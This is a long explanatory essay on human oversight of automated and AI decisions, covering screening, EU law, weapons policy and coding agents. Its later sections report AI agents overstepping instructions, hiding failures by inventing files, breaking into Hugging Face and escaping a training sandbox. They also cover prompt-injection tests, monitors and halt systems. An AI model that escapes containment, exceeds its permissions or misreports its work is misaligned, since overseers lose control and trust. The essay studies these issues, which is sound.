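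Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44% less reading. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, because finding more cancers at screening is of limited value if others are missed. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 and 93 cases according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

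The difference of 11 could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement wasn't more than 20% worse, and it did. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups.

Screening makes sense because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. About 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer. Screening missed between one and two of them and recalled about 15 healthy women for further tests. If every mistake counted equally, recalling nobody would be better, with 8 mistakes instead of 16 or 17.

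MASAI is strong evidence for dividing human attention according to risk. It had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it doesn't show that radiologists working with AI do better than the AI alone. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. On Norwegian scans, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, most of those interval cancers would have had only one reader.

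Other arrangements keep both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which the AI acted as an independent third reader. The radiologists didn't see its results, and scans it rated as risky went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This can catch cancers that two people missed, but it saves no reading time.

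### Where joint work beat both

People and AI together outperformed either alone in several tasks. One experiment discussed by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same design for different tasks. At identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55%, and the two together reached 69%, less than the AI alone. People could tell when the AI had the wrong bird, but had little idea when it was wrong about a review.

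In the table's medical successes (colitis, colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays), the people were also about as good as the AI or better. There will be fewer such tasks as AI improves.

Creating something, such as a text or an image, may be another exception. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the combination beat the better of the human and the AI alone by 0.19 on these tasks, though with only 34 results this could be chance. On decision tasks the combination lost by 0.27, and the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A person who drafts with an AI can keep the best parts of both versions, but a reviewer with two conflicting diagnoses has to choose one.

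Dividing the work between people and AI also looks promising. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to support conclusions. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the human or AI did better alone. The experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so testing the same task with and without the division is needed to isolate its effect.

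For a bank, this would mean having the loan officer gather information the AI lacks instead of repeating its assessment. She could phone an applicant whose income has suddenly dropped and ask whether he has lost his job or is on parental leave. The AI could then use the answer. If she has only the file the AI has already read, any reason she sees to overrule it is more likely to be imagined than real.

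## Laws and military rules that require a human, and who takes the blame, 1995–2026

A human reviewer may be worth keeping even if she makes an AI's decisions slightly less accurate. She can take responsibility, hear an appeal or show mercy, and many people believe that a serious decision about someone should come from a human who understands what it means. Partly for reasons like these, European law has restricted purely automated decisions since 1995, and similar arguments have shaped the rules on weapons.

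### What each reason requires

Nobody can punish a loan model or make it compensate an applicant it has wronged. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict the machines' behaviour well enough to deserve the blame for it. An officer's signature on every loan doesn't fill this gap well if she has only 96 seconds for each file, because she controls much less than the director who set her workload. If a human is required so that someone can be held responsible, that person can answer for the whole system without reviewing each case, just as manufacturers are already liable for defective products without anyone signing for each one.

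An appeals process needs a human reviewer only when someone objects to a decision. Reviewing 10,000 applications at 96 seconds each takes about 267 hours. If the model refuses 2,000 applicants and 100 of them appeal, the same 267 hours would allow two hours and 40 minutes for each appeal, enough to phone the applicant and check the documents. But people can appeal only if they know about the decision and have some idea what was wrong with it, and those with the least time or confidence may not try.

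Mercy is harder to postpone. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't fire, because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature. A later appeal could not have undone the soldier's death. Mercy sets a rule aside for a reason nobody listed beforehand, so it needs a person at the moment of decision, at least where the harm is irreversible. The same discretion leaves room for prejudice, as with the Kentucky judges who overrode the default more often for Black defendants.

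The argument from dignity goes furthest, because it would require a person to make every decision to kill, however accurate machines become. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, shouldn't have the power of life and death over people. One objection is that an artillery crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away doesn't consider its victims as individuals either. The argument also requires the person to consider each strike, since an officer who approves one without reviewing it shows the target no more respect than a machine would. Few people would apply the argument to minor decisions such as parking fines.

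### Europe's rule on automated decisions

The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", including judgements of their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had warned while drafting it that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Because of the word "solely", the right did not cover that situation, in which a person takes part but defers to the computer.

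In 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a similar rule in the 1995 Data Protection Directive and kept the word "solely". It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on people or affect them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The main purpose of human involvement here is to let people appeal. If automation is necessary for the contract, a bank can automate every loan decision and provide a person for the applicants who ask for one.

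Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI systems probably escape the rule because a person takes part in the decision. Europe's data protection authorities try to prevent this by counting human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. Courts can also examine what the person actually does. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam found that Uber's human review of drivers it had accused of fraud was little more than symbolic.

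### When a score is a decision

A German woman, called OQ in court papers, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

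This left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA didn't have to explain an automated decision if it hadn't made one, and a bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. A court in Wiesbaden therefore asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was a decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the EU court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

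The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, calculating it counts as the decision. A narrower reading would have let companies avoid the law by splitting the work between them. The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it. In a 2025 Austrian case, it added that companies must explain clearly how they used a person's data to reach the result.

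The judgment gives no threshold for a "determining role". The score plainly determines the outcome if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but if it refuses 60, the officer seems to have some influence. A bank could therefore show that its officers are independent by having them override the score more often, but the evidence on reviewers suggests that many of those extra overrides would be mistakes. An officer who gathers new facts before deciding would satisfy the rule with less loss of accuracy.

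Article 22 may change. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would let companies automate contract decisions even where a person could make them. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon a prohibition that has only limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft by the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own.

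### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. That organisation, such as a bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

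These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide not to use the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that they be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and stop the system safely. A lending program, for example, could stop safely by holding new applications in a queue instead of refusing them all.

Under *Article 14 human oversight*, the overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning on the screen may not be enough, because the experiments on automation bias found that instructions didn't prevent it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that inspectors using a checklist, which is cheap, can approve oversight that doesn't work, while experiments with real overseers take much more time and money. At the bank, an inspector with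 a checklist would confirm that a "reject" button exists. An experimenter would plant 50 wrong decisions among 1,000 and count how many the officers caught and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturned.

The strictest requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that one person can't countersign the other's conclusion. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both will confirm only 1%, provided their mistakes are independent, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. The law allows exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

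These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as lending, hiring, education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a private bank puts a lending model into service in November 2027, the rules will apply to it only once the bank significantly changes the design. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to introduce systems early and then avoid changing them, even when a model needs updating as the economy changes.

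### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some protect an official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies also do harm because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid answering for the results.

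In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its formula secret. The court relied partly on the judges' freedom to disagree with the score. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face-recognition software matched his photograph to a video of a shoplifter. The police chief said the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone, and pointed out that department policy didn't allow that. In both cases, the human check became an argument for using a tool that would have been hard to defend by itself.

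Green wants institutions to take on much of the oversight that these policies assign to individuals. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For a sentencing score, the evidence might come from an experiment in which judges decide similar cases with and without the score.

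Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the algorithm. It also follows from the argument about responsibility, because the people who choose a system would have to defend the choice. But a public body can also approve things by habit, and it will never see an error such as a mistyped income in one applicant's file. The proposal is also designed for governments. A private bank has no electorate to ask, so a regulator would have to take that role.

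### The operator in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it at the person's expense.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if necessary, which put her on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds:

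| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing the classification, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The software recognised the danger but delayed its response for a second, in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began a slowdown |
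| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's system was driving, and some months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage.

The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

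A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's phrase fits this outcome even though Vasquez was at fault. She could have put the phone away, but she couldn't bring back the second operator or rewrite the software. Research since Mackworth's clock had given Uber good reason to expect that people watching a car drive itself for hours would stop paying attention. If a company can foresee that a supervisor will fail, it shares the responsibility when she does. A law that only requires someone in the driver's seat could make this worse by providing someone to blame without making the car safer.

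### Replies from defenders of human oversight

Some defenders accept much of this criticism and ask for better working conditions. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, calls human oversight important but unreliable, and argues that its quality depends on relationships between people. Professionals learn to question a system by talking to colleagues, to its developers and to those it affects. An AI that gives confident answers may discourage them from asking a colleague, especially if the answers are flattering. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. On this view, a bank should give its officers time to discuss doubtful cases and a direct line to the model's developers. Experiments could test whether this would catch more errors, but those on reviewers have mostly studied people working alone.

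FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it goes wrong. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that AI systems penalise the person the AI Act requires, the one who can override them. For example, a user may have to start over if a model doesn't treat their correction as normal. Both are opinion pieces, but the point about authority applies to Tempe, where the person who could brake had no say over how the testing was done.

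Human involvement also slows decisions down, which can protect the public even when people are no more accurate than a machine. In 2016 Australia automated much of its recovery of supposed welfare overpayments, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The program spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, so someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits could appear to have worked all year. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The scheme was unlawful and wrongly claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people.

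Staff checking each case might never have questioned the legality of averaging. But at the old rate, the same mistake would have reached far fewer people before a court stopped it. Green could rightly answer that a proper legal review beforehand would have stopped it altogether. The Australian officials, however, went ahead despite legal warnings, so there is a case for having both legal review and staff checks.

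### Judgement over the use of force

The US military's rule, more than the others, allows a human to be responsible for a weapon without being in the loop. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible standard and that human judgment doesn't mean manual control of the weapon.

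Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a stretch of desert for two hours and destroy any radar of a certain type. The drone selects its target without human approval. The commander has still exercised judgement by choosing the weapon, place, time and kind of target, which puts her over the loop. Whether that judgement is adequate depends on how well she can predict what the drone will find. She can predict this better for two hours over empty desert than for two days over a town, where a school bus may be parked beside the radar.

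Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is used, unless the weapon is exempt or the deputy secretary of defense waives the review because of an urgent military need. The exemptions include some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. Bainbridge had similarly concluded that plant failures that develop within seconds are too fast for people to handle.

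Under the directive, a commander must answer for the decision to use the weapon, which addresses the argument about responsibility fairly well but the argument about mercy less well. A drone built to attack enemy soldiers, unlike one built to attack radars, would have fired at the man holding up his trousers unless someone had planned for a case like his. This is one reason the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others by target, area and duration.

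States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. A group of experts was to draft elements of an agreement before a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can block what most states want. The parties disagree about whether new law is needed and whether it should require human "control" or only "judgement". Requiring "control" could rule out the drone over the desert, which a "judgement" standard might allow.

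### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic had a contract dispute over who sets the limits on AI use. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI wasn't reliable enough for them. His case against them therefore rested on accuracy, and better models would weaken it in a way they would not weaken an objection based on dignity.

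Department officials replied that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

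The officials have a point about democratic control, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where no law requires a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, which it can revise without a vote in Congress. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. It said the terms included human responsibility for the use of force, though a commander who launches an autonomous weapon could meet that condition without seeing the target.

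## Supervising AI agents and the laboratories' own training runs, 2025–2026

A programmer who uses an AI agent sets the task, and the agent decides which files to read, which commands to run and what to change. AI laboratories also use agents to help build their next models, so both users and developers have to decide which steps need a person's approval.

### Asking before acting

Under its original settings, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for approval before changing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a fault in an online shop. The agent proposes a command that runs the shop's tests, then waits for her to allow or refuse it. If she allows it, the agent reads the result, proposes another command and waits again. She is in the loop, and can receive dozens or hundreds of these requests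 in a day's work.

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. But users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than a command that follows dozens of others. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because people can dislike a plan without thinking it dangerous.

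Many users had stopped reviewing commands. In Anthropic's August figures, 62% had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. This loss of attention after many requests in a row is usually called approval fatigue.

### One dangerous command

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic's screening software judged the same commands, and the published totals give this breakdown:

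| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the software caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the software did alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth request.

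The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Programmers protecting their own code would probably do better, but they would have to do far better to match the software. The commands were also meant to be easy to recognise as dangerous.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with software screening. This is weaker evidence, because a model graded the harm and users had chosen how to supervise the agent.

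### What the software screens

In August 2026 Anthropic made the screening software, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit project files without a check, and the user can review and undo the edits. A second model checks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, for anything destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems.

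The second model first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic tuned this step to block too much. The model then reasons at length about the actions it has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick step alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both steps together blocked 0.4%. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second step raised the share of actions wrongly let through from 6.6% to 17%.

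The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad command. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, this model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

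The user knows what she meant, which is information the software lacks. Asking her about the overwrite would be a better use of her attention than asking forty times about running tests. Auto mode partly works this way. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks her. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, manual approval resumes. She may then have to judge a difficult command in the middle of work she hasn't been following, which is close to the situation Bainbridge described.

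Outsiders can also make an agent issue dangerous commands by hiding instructions in a web page or file it reads, which is called prompt injection. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 such attacks on Anthropic's models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. With no permission checks at all, 0.09% succeeded on average against the company's latest models, so the low success rate was mostly due to the models rather than the screening. In a harder test, the safety company Apollo Research used synthetic attacks designed to get past the screening software, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

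Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It considers auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but arguably worse for those who read every command carefully.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

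These users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but users also have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that no longer stops to ask. The reasons for interrupting don't show that users were catching dangerous actions either. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Stopping something harmful wasn't among the five most common reasons.

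An agent can also decide when to consult a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It is harder to tell whether it asked at the right moments.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent may have needed less correction, or people may have become less attentive. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favours the first explanation.

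In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only about 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer. A model classified the actions, and no one inspected the underlying data.

### Can oversight wear down the overseer?

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that the damage goes beyond tiredness at the end of a session. An agent's user has her own work to finish, and must also judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. Some experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

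The more work a supervisor hands over to AI agents, the less she practises the skills she needs to check it, a problem Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A newcomer may never acquire those skills.

Her approvals can then affect later models. Suppose she approves a risky plan because its summary is short and confident. If the developer treats her approval as a sign of success in training, the next version learns to write short, confident summaries, which users check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, much as ratings can teach a model sycophancy, except that here people are approving actions instead of answers. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn which failures people rarely notice, and they cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files.

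Decades of research on automation support the claim about lost skill, although much of the direct evidence on AI agents comes from early studies and users' own reports. The feedback loop is a possibility, but the paper reports no measurement of it. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that fatigue would be only part of the problem. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later, so a developer who trained on their approvals would get bad labels even from the start of a session.

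### Remedies and three objections

Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies that slow the user down at important moments, such as asking her to record her own view before seeing the agent's or to say what evidence would change her mind. Other remedies save her attention for decisions that need it. The agent works within fixed limits, software checks whatever requires no judgement, and she reviews related changes together. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate the work, and have people regularly do the task without AI. They can also drop output targets that reward quick approval and choose overseers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

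An employer can test whether any of this works by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. A reviewer who misses several needs a break or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test of this kind, with one canary per person. Planted errors should also help reviewers stay alert, since people detect common signals better than rare ones. But reviewers might learn to recognise the canaries, and an employer could use the results to judge their general performance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

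One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent's actions have to be authorised while it is still working, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's data do show people adapting, since experienced users supervise differently, but nobody has shown that these users catch more harmful actions as a result.

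Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no screen design cures exhaustion. Auto mode is the strongest evidence for this objection, because it caught far more than people did. But it does so by taking over most of the reviewing, and it doesn't help users stay skilled.

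The last objection is that better-aligned agents won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences depends on the same judgement that is deteriorating. An agent can also do harm while trying to help. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and auto mode blocked it when it tried to use a role with full control of the account.

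### Twice as many changes to review

Suppose a company orders its developers to double their output with AI. Each developer then proposes twice as many code changes, and the share that the company later reverts doesn't rise.

This would be good evidence that the extra changes weren't failing in obvious ways. But if the number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays constant, the number of reversals doubles too. The measure also counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Programmers often repair a faulty change with another change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Code that works but that nobody on the team understands doesn't count as a failure, though it makes later repairs harder. If busy reviewers looked less carefully, they could miss more faults without the share of reversals rising.

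Human review can still stop an agent. In an incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a reviewer blocked an agent's unsanctioned change.

### Decisions people still make in training

AI now writes most of the code at the laboratories. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. According to IFP, a US think tank, the letter claims that the companies are close to fully automating this research.

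People still decide whether to start a training run, how much evidence of safety to demand, whether a warning justifies stopping, and who may use the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes when these decisions are made. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

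During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models in sealed environments with no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, to test the containment. Once staff have a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and code, according to the Chinese site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited group of employees used it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. Because few people were using the model, the company could correct it before it reached the public.

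Such decisions are based on a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as a goal and says that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard because each increase in capability brings new complexity. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. Someone must therefore write down why a run is safe enough, but the argument can still be wrong.

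### Two and a half hours

Once a run is under way, a second model monitors it. Under rules that Fortune (2026) described in August, OpenAI's monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run.

OpenAI wrote those rules after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped many research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

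On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a fault in the network settings to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed both on 1 October with the models' internet access cut off.

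In November the company introduced a halt system called Control Room. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that produces the model's output has to check with Control Room that the job may continue. After an instruction to stop, the output ends within 35 seconds, whatever the job's own code does. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request, so the models stop.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed before that decision. Wiener had worried that people would understand a fast machine's mistake too late, but in this case the run continued even after a person had seen the alert. Control Room partly addresses this by letting the monitoring model order a halt when it finds a problem, as The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*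 explains.

Automatic halts suit training better than flying because a false alarm that stops a training run wastes time and computing, but one that interrupts a flight can cause a crash. After a halt, people can focus on deciding whether to restart. The system still depends on the monitor detecting the problem. Monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI says it has designed its training to make hidden intentions less likely.

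The staff who make these decisions also work for a company that wants its runs to finish. In November OpenAI announced that people from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. An assessor who couldn't talk freely to staff might have read about the September alert without learning that people disagreed over what to do.

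### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers should leave time for such decisions before anything goes wrong. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first and because he thinks people can build AI safely and benefit greatly from it. But he wants companies to slow down enough to build it safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and that would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI.

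Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary.

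As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait gives people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in its model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The waiting periods do more if companies keep them up as AI takes over more of the research:

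| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
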